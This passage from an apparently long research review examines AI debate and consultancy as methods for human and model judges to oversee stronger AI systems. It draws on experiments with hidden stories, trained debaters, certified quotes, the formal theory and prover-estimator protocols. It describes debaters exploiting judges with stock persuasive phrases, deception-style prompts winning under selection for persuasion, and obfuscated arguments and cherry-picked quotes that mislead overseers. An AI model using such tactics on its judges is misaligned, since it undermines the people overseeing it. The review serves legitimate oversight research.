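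The 60% floor for people can also be applied to the earlier experiment. Michael and colleagues did not test judges without help, and the 50% floor rests on judges saying that they had no idea. People who feel they have no idea may still guess better than chance. With a floor of 60%, human debate closed 74% of the gap instead of 80%, and consultancy closed 43% instead of 56%.

Letting human judges ask questions between rounds made no difference to accuracy in debate. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, because a judge can use questions to steer the debaters towards whatever the judge is unsure about. Combining the answers of up to six judges per question, with more weight on confident answers, helped much more, and accuracy in debate reached 95% to 98%.

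They also sorted the causes of all 161 wrong judgments. In 74% of those in consultancies, the judge failed to extract key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In 67% of those in debates, the debater defending the right answer used the evidence badly, usually by choosing poor quotations. The same pattern appears with human advocates, but it is weaker.

### More persuasive advocates

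If overseers must rely on advocates for evidence, it matters a great deal what happens as the advocates get more persuasive. Khan and colleagues tested this with best-of-*N*, in which an advocate writes *N* versions of its argument and another model, which hasn't seen the story either, picks the one it rates most convincing. Increasing *N* makes the advocate more persuasive without any training or anyone knowing the right answer.

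They made 20 debaters this way from four models, had them debate each other, and gave each an Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

The strongest debater in the human experiments, GPT-4-Turbo with *N* = 16, was rated 141 points above plain Claude 2.1, so it should beat Claude 2.1 about 69% of the time. The researchers averaged over both sides of each question, so a rating reflects how well a model persuades both when it is right and when it is wrong.

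Debaters were more persuasive when defending the right answer, and this advantage grew with their rating. When copies of the same model debated each other, judgments were also more accurate at higher ratings. This held for three different model judges. But in consultancy, selecting for persuasiveness helped consultants with the wrong answer more than those with the right one, so the judge became less accurate as the consultant's rating rose.

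A test with human judges partly confirmed this. The judges were less accurate with two lower-rated models as debaters than with GPT-4 debaters in any of the experiments. But their accuracy was about the same with both weaker models, even though the models' ratings differed by 139 points. Ratings from model judges apparently don't fully carry over to people.

The better debaters within each family of models used more and longer genuine quotations, which probably explains a good part of the result. Persuading a judge who can't see the story takes evidence, and the right answer has more good evidence behind it. The result calls for some caution because developers had trained all these models to be helpful and honest, which may have made them unusually bad at defending wrong answers. The range of skill was also narrow by today's standards, since all the models date from 2023 or so.

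### Training advocates to win

Best-of-*N* only selects among arguments that a model already produces. Training can teach it new ones, including tricks that exploit the judge.

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) reports an early attempt to train debaters, using versions of Claude 2. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's, and training rewarded it for winning. The model judge was trained at the same time on the correct answers to the training questions. On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% during training. A judge that saw only the question and the answers stayed at about 67%.

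In early runs without judge training, the debater learned a stock phrase that swayed the judge, saying that the right answer might appear correct at first glance but that the other was better supported. Training the judge alongside the debater stopped this. Debater skill was not strongly related to judge accuracy, unlike in the best-of-*N* tournament.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to win debates in front of a GPT-4-Turbo judge. The judge had learned from human judgments in earlier experiments and received no further training. It was about 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with the debater they started from. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge did not improve its accuracy.

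Most of the value of their experiment is in the comparison procedures, which separate the ingredients of debate:

| Procedure | What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One advocate, right half the time | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's case separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both sides' cases together, written without sight of each other | 75% |
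| Debate | Both sides' cases together, with replies | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between single consultancy and debate come from hearing both sides. At most two come from letting the advocates answer each other, and even those may come from a difference in training, because all three kinds of consultancy used the model trained as a single consultant. Judges were also just as accurate with one-turn debates, which have no replies, as with two-turn debates. The main benefit of a second advocate for a judge who can't see the text seems to be a second selection of evidence. Irving and colleagues had hoped for more from refutation, and refutation may matter more with advocates that are better at it.

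Training also changed how the models argued. The fully trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the starting model's. The consultant seemed to quote less over time, though the data were noisy, and by the end 98% of the quotations in its second speech repeated ones from its first. Debaters' win rates with the trained judge correlated almost perfectly (0.98) with their win rates when a different model judged, but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51, so the consultant had partly learned what worked on one particular judge.

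Researchers can also improve a debater by changing only its instructions. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) started with 35 prompts in seven styles, such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. In each of 20 generations, they had the prompts compete in hidden-text debates, dropped the worst half, and had a model write variations on the rest. They selected prompts for persuading the judge in one version, and for helping the judge find the right answer in another.

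Prompts selected for persuasion did as well as or better than the others on new questions, and their accuracy fell less between the selection questions and the new ones (the drops differed by up to about 14%). This is encouraging because persuasion can be measured without knowing the answers. But the question sets had only 3 to 100 questions. In the ten-question run, a prompt's rating correlated strongly with the judge's accuracy (*r* = 0.89), but the researchers had deliberately kept a family of bad prompts in the population, which may explain some of the correlation. In a 100-question run, the rational style led for most of the 20 generations, but prompts based on deception overtook it in the last two. One run doesn't prove much, but anyone selecting for persuasion should check whether this recurs.

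### What certified quotes give the judge

Verified quotes make all of these experiments possible. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the judge the coin. Khan and colleagues make the same point about stories. Without verified quotes, a dishonest debater could invent a different plot in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge would have no way to choose between the two versions.

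The system checks whether a quotation's exact words appear in the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. It labels each quotation as verified or unverified, and the judge's instructions are to trust only verified quotations. Model judges sometimes believed unverified ones anyway.

The researchers also removed parts of the transcript. Model judges were least accurate when they saw only arguments, better when they saw arguments and quotations, and best when they saw only quotations. The arguments helped the dishonest side more. Of the 16 human judges who filled in a survey, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. So judges who can't see the full text still read some of the story through the quotations, and may do best when they rely on them.

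A verified quotation can still mislead a judge who can't see the surrounding text. One question in Radhakrishnan's update asks where a character called Dan took another called Blote. The right answer is a prison and the wrong one is a time machine factory. The debater arguing for the factory quoted Dan finding a company called "Time, Incorporated" in a directory, then Blote admiring what he took for an assembly area. Every quotation was real, but Blote was mistaken about where he was. The debater arguing for the prison quoted the decisive passage, in which Dan remarks that this is where people "do time" and the machine passes through a barred door. The system marked that quotation as unverified. It marks quotations with small copying errors the same way as made-up ones, so a judge who followed the instructions would have ignored the best evidence.

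It is unclear how far this extends beyond stories. For mathematics or physics, Khan and colleagues suggest that simulators or experimental data could replace quotations, but they note that models may know things that are hard to cite or verify with any tool. Michael and colleagues have a similar worry about knowledge drawn from a great many examples, such as an expert's intuition. A debater can settle a question about a story with 3.5% of its text, but there may be no short passage that justifies an intuition.

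### How much of the story gets out

A judge who can't see the text is weak only as long as most of it stays hidden. In the debates run by Michael and colleagues, debaters could quote 500 characters a round, so quoting an average story in full would have taken about 55 rounds, while the debates averaged 2.7. The length penalty and the quotation limit both help keep the text hidden, and the limit probably accounts for most of the effect.

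Radhakrishnan set no limit on how much debaters could quote, but planned to add a penalty if the amount rose sharply during training. It stayed roughly constant. The trained debaters of Arnesen and colleagues, however, quoted nearly twice as much as the model they started from, which shows that training can push debaters to reveal more text. It would be a mistake to credit debate with an improvement that came from letting the judge read more of the story. Researchers can guard against this by reporting how much text each judge saw, or by giving another judge the same number of words from random parts of the story.

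Revealing a lot of text is less worrying when the advocates have an enormous amount of material. A thousand characters are 3.5% of one of these stories but a negligible fraction of the published literature on a scientific question. With that much material, though, a few short quotations might not be enough to settle anything.

### Stories the judge may already know

Human judges are unlikely to have read the stories, most of which date from the 1950s to the 1970s. The experiments also avoid giving anyone two questions about the same story, since the first debate would reveal part of the plot and make the second easier.

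Withholding a story from a model judge doesn't work if the model remembers the plot. The Project Gutenberg stories are in the public domain, and Michael and colleagues think GPT-4 probably saw them in training. This does no harm when GPT-4 is a debater, because debaters get the story anyway. But if GPT-4 is the judge and researchers train it on correct answers, it may learn to rely on its memory and ignore the debate, in which case the debaters would get no useful feedback.

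The usual check is to ask the judge the question without any debate. The model judge in the table above scored 48% this way, about chance, so it evidently couldn't answer from memory when it saw only the question. The Claude 2 judge scored 67%. This doesn't show that it had memorised the texts, since people without the story scored 60% on somewhat different questions. Some questions in that experiment were about magazine articles, such as one on how an American president might hide an affair, where general knowledge helps.

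Asking a judge the question on its own can also miss some of what it remembers. A model might not recognise a story from one question about a character called Johnny, but might recall the plot after reading several verbatim passages. Its accuracy would then rise above 48% when it saw a debate, and the arguments would seem to have helped. None of these experiments tested for this. Khan and colleagues found that quotations alone worked better than quotations with arguments, which could be because quotations are good evidence, but also because they jog the judge's memory.

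The results with human judges don't have this problem and also show a large benefit from debate. For model judges, the simplest solution is to use stories written after the model's training ended. A quicker test would be to show the judge the quotations from a debate and ask what happens next in the story, since a judge that can answer already knows the text.

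## Whether a reading limit restricts computation or knowledge

A judge who has a few minutes with a story seems only somewhat better informed than one who never sees it, so a reading limit may restrict knowledge as well as time to think. Corrected for guessing, the results from Khan and colleagues show that people who saw only the question and two answers knew the answer to about 20% of questions. People who had between 40 seconds and five minutes with a story knew 31% to 36%. The questions differed, so this comparison is rough.

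### Two limits and two tests

A judge has a **knowledge limit** when their data do not determine the answer, so that even perfect reasoning with unlimited time would leave them unsure. For example, a judge who can't see how a coin landed can't work out which side is up. A judge has a **computation limit** when their data do determine the answer, but they can't work it out in the steps available. Anyone who knows what a prime number is has all the data needed to count the primes below a trillion, but hardly anyone could do it by hand.

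The judge's data settle a question if the same answer is right in every version of the world that fits those data and what the judge already knew. Stories rarely prove anything this strictly, so for a question like the one about Russell's greatest fear, "every" has to mean "nearly every".

"Possession" is harder to pin down. A judge with five minutes has access to all 5,000 words of a story but reads perhaps 850 to 1,650 of them. If possession means access, the clock imposes a computation limit. If it means having read the words, the clock imposes mostly a knowledge limit. Two tests avoid the word by looking at what would help the judge:

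- **More time.** Would more time with the same material close the gap? If so, the judge has a computation limit.
- **Missing text.** Would the missing text close the gap with no more time? If so, the judge has a knowledge limit.

Here is how four judges do on them:

| Judge | More time? | Missing text? |
|---|---|---|
| Skims a story for five minutes | Yes | Partly, if someone hands over the right passages |
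| Never sees the story, but has no deadline | Hardly | Yes |
| Has a short, hard proof and a week | Yes, given enough of it | Nothing is missing |
| Has a story in Hungarian and reads no Hungarian | No | The text is already there |

More time would clearly help a judge who has to skim, because researchers pick questions that hurried readers miss and untimed readers get right, as Michael and colleagues did. It is less clear whether supplying text would help. Giving the judge the whole story changes nothing, since it is already on the screen, but giving them the right page might help a lot. Snippets did help in the 90-second experiment, even though half of them came from writers defending the wrong answer.

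The judge who never sees the story could think about the question for a week and learn almost nothing. Giving this judge the story would close the gap, but only because they have half an hour to read it. A judge given the story and only five minutes would be the skimming judge. So supplying the missing text gives a clean test result only when the judge already has enough time to read it.

A judge may be able to read a proof in ten minutes but need the rest of the week to understand it. Every step follows from the ones before, so a judge who knows the definitions has all the information needed to check the proof, and a time limit restricts only computation. Some people would never understand the proof however long they had, and researchers study that skill gap with other experiments.

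The Hungarian story fails both tests, which shows that the second one is too narrow. The judge has every page of the story but lacks a dictionary and a grammar. Without them, the text fits almost any plot, so this is a knowledge limit, and the test should cover anything the judge lacks. Judges who supervise French translation with only a dictionary, as Cotra suggests, mostly have a computation limit, because the dictionary makes progress possible but slow.

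### What the clock takes away

The case for saying that a clock on reading restricts knowledge goes like this:

1. Words on a screen help a judge only once the judge has read them.
2. Under the limits used so far, a person can read at most a third of the story.
3. On hard questions, that part usually doesn't settle the answer.
4. So when time runs out, most judges who answer wrongly lack the data, as they would if someone had hidden the rest of the story.

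The first premise is not quite true, because a judge with limited reading time can still learn something about text they haven't read. If they search a 5,000-word passage for "radium gun" and find nothing, they know the phrase doesn't appear anywhere in it. A judge can't do this when the text is hidden, though a search only finds words the judge thinks to look for.

The second premise holds for nearly everyone, apart from very fast readers like the one in Bowman and colleagues' study.

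The argument depends mostly on the third premise, and the evidence for it is good but indirect. Readers judged that about a quarter of the hard questions need a third of the text or more, and five minutes is too short to find and read that much. But judges who had snippets still got about a quarter of the questions wrong. Presumably some of them saw the decisive sentence but drew the wrong conclusion, or needed more of the surrounding text to understand it. The data can't separate these two possibilities.

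A cleaner experiment would take the story away after five minutes and then let half the judges think for an hour. If the extra hour helped, the judges had lacked time to reason about what they had read; otherwise, they had lacked data. None of the experiments described so far did this. The nearest evidence is that the median judge in the 90-second study answered before the story disappeared, without using the 30 seconds that followed.

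The obvious reply is that choosing where to look and combining fragments are both computation. The fast reader had the same story and the same five minutes as the other participants, so the higher score must come from how that person used the time. Pang and colleagues' hurried readers also improved with practice. Someone who has found three scattered paragraphs still has to infer what happened between them within the time limit. In the theory of computation, reading a symbol takes a step like any other operation, so a machine with fewer steps than its input has symbols cannot read the whole input. On that accounting, a reading limit is a very tight computation limit.

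This reply is right about why judges end up without the decisive passage, but they still lack it, so an advocate can help a skimming judge in ten seconds by quoting it. Quotations don't help the judge with the proof, who has already read every line and needs someone to explain a step or point out the faulty one.

The reply also gets stronger as the limit gets longer. With 20 minutes, most people could read the whole story once, and their remaining mistakes would mostly come from hasty reasoning. So a limit of 40 seconds or five minutes mostly restricts knowledge but also restricts some computation, and the restriction shifts towards computation as the limit approaches the time needed to read the text.

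### The judge in the formal theory

In the original theory of debate, the judge's only limit is computation. Irving and colleagues modelled the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning that the number of steps it may take grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. That is always enough to read the whole question. A person skimming a story has too few steps to read every word, so the two limits have little in common.

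"AI Safety via Debate" proves that with perfect play by both debaters, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a trillion, and how many of them lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they repeat the process. After 40 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has only had to do some addition and one primality test, and no information was hidden from the judge.

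Most of the later experiments hid information from the judge, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports the objection that this limits how well they can test the theory. A good result with hidden text is evidence that advocates bring out the relevant facts, but it provides little evidence about whether a judge can follow reasoning that is beyond them.

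Later theory still limits the judge's computation, but does so by capping how often the judge may consult human judgment. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models that judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers a yes-or-no question in one step. The limit is meant for tasks like drafting a long contract, where one misplaced comma can cost millions and having experts read every draft would be far too expensive.

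*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the same model, gives a simple version of the protocol. Suppose someone asks an AI system to review the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out studies with clear methodological flaws. Deciding what counts as a clear flaw takes human judgment.

1. Alice writes out every step of the review, including her prediction of what a person would say about each study.
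2. Bob points to one step that he thinks is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, consulting a person at most once.

However long the review is, the cost in human judgment stays the same. Alice and Bob need only a little more computation than it takes to do the review properly. (Two debaters are necessary here. The classic methods by which a weak checker can verify the work of a single powerful machine break down when correctness depends on an oracle.)

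In this model the person always knows the correct answer about any single step. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that formal work of this kind treats human judgments as defining what is correct. That is reasonable for "Is this flaw serious?" but not for "Did Russell talk to himself in chapter two?", which has an answer the judge may not know.

The post on oracles extends the model to cover ignorance. It adds a second oracle for the AI system's own judgment, and lets both oracles answer "I don't know". The AI oracle can answer everything the human one can, and more. But the extension assumes that a person could replace any answer from the AI oracle with a longer series of steps that people can judge. This turns missing knowledge into extra computation, sometimes an absurd amount. For example, a model may have learned a quick rule of thumb from its training data, while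 the version that people could check is about as long as the training data.

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) think AI systems' advantage over people is more likely to come from learning facts about the world that people haven't learned than from computing more, as work on scalable oversight largely assumes. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It appears to solve a problem that is intractable in general, probably because it has learned which cases occur in nature. If they are right, much of the theory concerns limits on the overseer's computation, which matter less than limits on its knowledge.

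### Counting the bits a judge reads

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure that comes closer to a reading limit. **Debate query complexity** is the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect, in the input and the debate transcript together, to be sure of deciding correctly. It does not limit the length of the transcript or how much the judge thinks about the bits they have read.

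If the answer can depend on any of the *n* bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* of them, which is about 20 for an input of a million bits. This is because a judge who reads *ℓ* bits, choosing each one after seeing the last, has fewer than 2^*ℓ* places where they might ever look, and those places must include all *n* bits.

The surprise is that debate gets close to this bound. Suppose a circuit with *s* logic gates can compute the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the name of the gate, which takes log₂ *s* bits, and then three more bits: the gate's output and its two inputs. The total is

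log₂ *s* + 3.

A judge needs to read 23 bits to decide a debate about a circuit with a million gates, and 43 bits for one with a trillion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a judge who reads only some multiple of log *n* bits can decide essentially the same problems that debate can decide efficiently when the judge reads everything.

An average story in the hidden-text experiments has 27,700 characters, or about 220,000 bits, so the lower bound is 18 bits, or a little over two characters. The judges in the human debates saw about 970 characters of the story, as well as all the arguments. The comparison is unfair to the judges because the theory assumes all-powerful debaters and a function that everyone knows exactly, and nobody has a circuit that computes the answer to a question like what Russell's greatest fear is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open question whether debates between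 real language models scale in this way.

The 23 bits show only that one gate out of a million works. The judge can still conclude that the other gates work too, because Bob wanted to find a faulty one and would have named it if it existed. So the debate makes up for the judge's knowledge limit by assuming that Bob can find any mistake Alice makes.

### When nobody can find the flaw

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that people arguing for wrong answers in debates, mostly about physics puzzles, could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the **obfuscated arguments** problem.

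Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. Fast tests show that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that it is prime, and argues that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false but can't say which, because that would be a step towards factoring the number. The same thing happens each time the dishonest debater splits the claims into smaller ranges.

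Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long, since the two sides' arguments look so different. Their physics examples are more worrying. In these, the debater starts with the wrong answer and picks a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the claim is true and supports the answer, then defends that claim the same way, and so on. After enough rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

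Suppose an argument like this has 100 steps, and one is false. A judge who checks ten steps at random will find nothing wrong nine times out of ten, and would need to check 50 to have an even chance of finding the false one. The honest debater can only say that there is a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument, so the judge has no good way to tell the two cases apart. The honest arguments in the physics debates were also long. Two had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out.

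Nothing is hidden from this judge, who would find the error given time to check every step, so the limit is on computation. Learning which step is false would also help the judge at once, just as a quotation helps a judge who is skimming a story. Someone who has read the story can supply the quotation, but neither debater here knows which step is false, because both have a computation limit too.

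Michael and colleagues may not have found obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem because their debaters had read the whole story and a few short passages were usually enough to settle the question. Hiding the text or limiting the time weakens only the judge, so experiments of either kind are unlikely to produce an argument that defeats the honest debater as well. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly call hidden text a poor proxy for a gap in capability, because even a judge who knows the subject can fall for a lie that takes more reasoning than they can follow.

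### Prover-estimator debate

One response is to stop requiring Bob to find the flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a paper first released in 2025, do this by giving the two debaters different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each of them is to be true.
3. Alice picks one whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
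4. They repeat this with the claim she picked, until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

Alice earns points in proportion to the size of Bob's error when she is right about its direction. If neither of them can locate a problem, Bob wins.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten smaller ones, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 points. If she does the same at the next level, his estimate there is off by about 1 point. Alice can't gain much, because she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

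An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable, which roughly means that small doubts about the parts add up to only a small doubt about the whole. If each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong, for some modest number *ρ*. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works. To overturn that majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so *ρ* is 4. But if a conclusion needs all 100 of its claims to be true, *ρ* is 100. When an argument is too unstable, Bob wins even if it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety, since the judge can't tell good unstable arguments from bad ones.

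The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. The proof allows Bob an amount of computation that includes a factor of 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of smaller claims per round. For ten claims, that factor is about a billion. The main theorem in the first version defined stability incorrectly, and three of the authors later found and fixed the error.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol that removes the first of these weaknesses. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small mistakes, in which case she loses, or picks one of her claims at random to pursue. If Alice is lying when she says that two thirds of the studies are favourable, at least a quarter of the studies she calls favourable are not. Bob has at least a 25% chance of picking one of these in a single try and at least a 94% chance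 in ten, without knowing which they are.

They also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better. For an argument with *d* levels, Bob and the judge together need on the order of *ρ*^*d* human judgments, including those Bob only predicts. With *ρ* = 4 and five levels, that is about a thousand. With *ρ* = 100 and two levels, it is 10,000, no better than checking every claim.

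A mathematical proof is usually this second kind of argument, since one false step can ruin it. This doesn't matter for a proof of a page or two, because Bob can check every step. When a proof runs to thousands of pages, mathematicians can give a formal version to a program that checks every step. A program can't do this for a long legal or scientific argument in which every step has to hold and takes human judgment to assess.

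## Evidence picked by the judge and evidence picked by the advocates

A judge who skims a story for a minute may read about as many words of it as a judge who sees only quotes from it. The skimming judge chooses which words to read, while advocates who want to win choose them for the other judge.

Courts also differ in who picks the evidence. Michael and colleagues compare debate to the adversarial system of common-law countries, in which each side's lawyers present the evidence that helps their client. In an inquisitorial system, a neutral magistrate runs the investigation. A hidden-text judge is roughly like a juror, while a time-limited judge is more like a magistrate who has only five minutes to investigate.

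### How much of the story each judge reads

At 250 words a minute, a 5,000-word story takes 20 minutes, so a judge who reads steadily for *t* minutes covers *t*/20 of it. The share that advocates revealed in the hidden-text experiment fits on the same scale:

| What the judge gets | Words of the story | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds with the text | 167 | 3% |
| 90 seconds with the text | 375 | 7.5% |
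| 5 minutes with the text | 1,250 | 25% |
| Quotes in a human debate | about 175 | 3.5% |
| Quotes in a human consultancy | about 290 | 5.8% |

The quotes in a debate therefore take about 42 seconds to read. With the same correction for guessing, judges of human debates knew the answer to 68% of questions, compared with 31% for people who had 40 seconds with the text, even though the debate judges had harder questions. The debate judges also had the arguments to help them (a whole session averaged about 1,000 words), so the quotes can't account for the whole difference. Consultancy judges saw more of the story than debate judges but knew the answer to only 48% of questions.

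One reason is that most of a story is irrelevant to any given question. Suppose an answer depends on a single 50-word passage. Someone who reads 175 consecutive words from a random point in the story has about a 1 in 40 chance of reading the whole passage, because those words contain only 126 of the story's 4,951 possible 50-word passages. A debater who has read the story can go straight to the passage.

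Searching is better than reading at random, but the judge has to know what to search for, and the words in the answers are a poor guide. Pang and colleagues tried always choosing the option that shares the most words with the text, and were right 26.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

A judge who skims sees a patchy sample, but nobody chose it to mislead them. The debater with the wrong answer, who has also read the whole story, looks for the passage most likely to fool the judge. So 175 words picked by two opposed advocates can help the judge more than 1,250 words the judge picked, but 290 words picked by one dishonest consultant can leave the judge worse off than seeing none.

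The experiments with time limits and snippets mixed both kinds of evidence. In the single-turn study by Parrish and colleagues, on average, each argument came with 2.4 snippets and the snippets for both answers totaled at most 1,200 characters, or about 4% of a story.

### "Never mentioned"

Some claims are easy to check with the text but very hard to check without it. Parrish and colleagues give an example in the two-turn study, a question about the main concern of an alien ship in *The Snare* (Smith, 1956). In the story, four people walk into an ancient ship on the Moon, and the machine that runs it carries them off towards its masters' planet. The right answer is that the machine wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters. The wrong answer replaces the masters with bounty hunters.

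The writer defending the right answer pointed out that bounty hunters "are never mentioned in the story." The other writer argued that masters who want their captives undamaged are probably bounty hunters. Both writers accurately quoted the same line, in which the machine worries that its masters will be displeased if a passenger arrives damaged. The line fits both answers equally well.

A judge with the text can search for "bounty" and find nothing within a few seconds. This isn't quite conclusive, because a story can describe bounty hunters without using the word. But the judge can then search for "masters" and settle the question in well under five minutes. The first hit is a passenger asking what the masters will do with them, and the machine replies that they "merely wish to question and examine you."

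A judge without the text can't run either search, and has to reason that if the story mentioned bounty hunters, the advocate who needed them would have quoted the line. That reasoning works here. Neither writer on the bounty hunters' side quoted the phrase, and the one who wrote the rebuttal called the masters "likely bounty hunters from context clues", which more or less concedes that the story doesn't mention them. If a single consultant had defended the wrong answer, probably no one would have told the judge that the phrase was missing, and the judge would have had to think to ask for a line containing it.

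The inference depends on the opponent catching false claims. Honest debaters sometimes overlook important evidence, so a false claim that something was "never mentioned" could go unchallenged because nobody remembered the line that mentions it.

The interface could easily fix part of this problem by certifying searches as well as quotes, so that a debater could show the judge that "bounty" occurs zero times. Certified searches would reveal almost nothing of the story and would give the judge one of the few advantages that a skimming judge has. None of the hidden-text experiments described above included them.

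### What a quote is worth

How much should a judge trust a real quote from someone who may be defending the wrong answer? Suppose consultants are honest half the time. An honest one shows the judge a decisive quote 80% of the time. A dishonest one finds a plausible quote 40% of the time, and the judge can't tell a decisive quote from a plausible one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a consultant who shows a quote is honest is

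(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 67%.

So the quote raises the judge's belief from 50% to 67%. If the consultant shows no quote, belief falls to 25%, because 20% of honest consultants and 60% of dishonest ones show none.

Now add an opponent who refutes half of the false quotes and none of the true ones. A dishonest advocate then has an unrefuted quote only 20% of the time, and the calculation becomes

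(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%.

The judge may not have read another word of the story, but the opponent's failure to object is evidence. A judge who sides with an advocate only when there is an unrefuted quote would be right 70% of the time without the opponent and 80% with one. (The numbers are invented, so their resemblance to the 74% and 84% from the human experiment means nothing.)

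Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants need a lot of evidence because nobody believes them otherwise, while a debater's claim gains credibility when the opponent can't refute it. This may explain why consultants quoted more of the story than debaters did.

All of this depends on lies being easier to refute than truths. If the opponent successfully discredits a share *r* of true quotes and a share *s* of false ones, the odds that an unrefuted quote comes from an honest advocate are

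2 × (1 − *r*) / (1 − *s*).

When *r* and *s* are equal, the opponent adds nothing and the judge is back at 67%. Some dishonest debaters in the human experiment persuaded the judge that the honest one was lying, so *r* isn't zero in practice. A cautious judge could ignore silence and accept only positive proof. Michael and colleagues mention this fallback, though it gives up much of debate's power, and they hope judges can rely more on silence as debaters improve.

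A judge who searches alone gets better evidence but less of it. Suppose this judge finds a decisive passage on 30% of questions, a misleading one on 5%, and nothing on the rest. The passages the judge finds support the right answer 86% of the time, more often than even the unrefuted quote does. But the judge has to guess on the other 65% of questions, and gets only 62.5% right overall.

The length of the source also matters much more when an advocate picks the evidence. Suppose that any given passage has a 5% chance of seeming, by coincidence, to support the wrong answer. A dishonest consultant with ten passages to choose from finds at least one misleading passage 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With a hundred passages, the figure is 99%. The quote is then almost useless as evidence, since an honest consultant can't find a supporting quote much more often than that. A passage that the judge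 opens at random misleads 5% of the time, however long the source is. So certified quotes from a short story may be much more trustworthy than equally genuine quotes from a large library.

The freedom to pick evidence can even hurt the advocate who has it. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender who commits to one public experiment, but can then run more in private and reveal only the results they like. The receiver doesn't know how many more the sender can run. If the receiver is uncertain enough about this, and the sender would gain from hiding results, the sender does worse than if they could commit to running only the public experiment. Presumably an honest consultant is hurt in the same way, because the judge has to discount their good quotes when a dishonest consultant could have cherry-picked similar ones.

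### When interested parties reveal everything

Economists have studied decision makers who depend on people who can withhold evidence but can't forge it, which is close to what certified quotes allow. In the simplest case, sellers know how good their products are and can prove it for free. If buyers assume that a product without proof is of average quality, sellers of the best products will show their proof. The average quality of the remaining products then falls, so sellers of the next best products show theirs, and so on until buyers can safely assume that any product without proof is of the lowest quality. This happens even if no competitor exposes the sellers who withhold proof.

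In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) studied when a decision maker can rely on information from interested parties, and when competition between those parties is also needed. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the decision maker reasons well about strategy, knows what the parties want, and is well informed about the relevant facts. Competition isn't generally enough for a naive or poorly informed decision maker, but if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, it can reduce or even remove the need for knowledge and sophistication.

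A hidden-text judge who faces one consultant doesn't know whether the story ever explains what the masters want. If the consultant says that the text contains nothing relevant, the judge can't tell whether that is a lie, and a judge who always assumes the worst will punish honest consultants too. Buyers have more reason to be suspicious when a seller doesn't mention quality, because they know that every product has some.

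Debate does better on this account because it sets the parties against each other. Gentzkow and Kamenica, who study competition between persuaders, restate Milgrom and Roberts' condition that all the information is revealed if, whatever the truth is, some party wants it known. In a debate between a right answer and a wrong one, the debater with the right answer wants the judge to see why it is right. A consultant has that incentive only in the half of sessions where the consultant has the right answer.

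The condition also fails if both debaters defend wrong answers, because neither gains by revealing the truth. The experiments on stories rule this out by always including the right answer. People overseeing a real system wouldn't have that guarantee, unless debaters could choose their own answers, as Irving and colleagues originally proposed.

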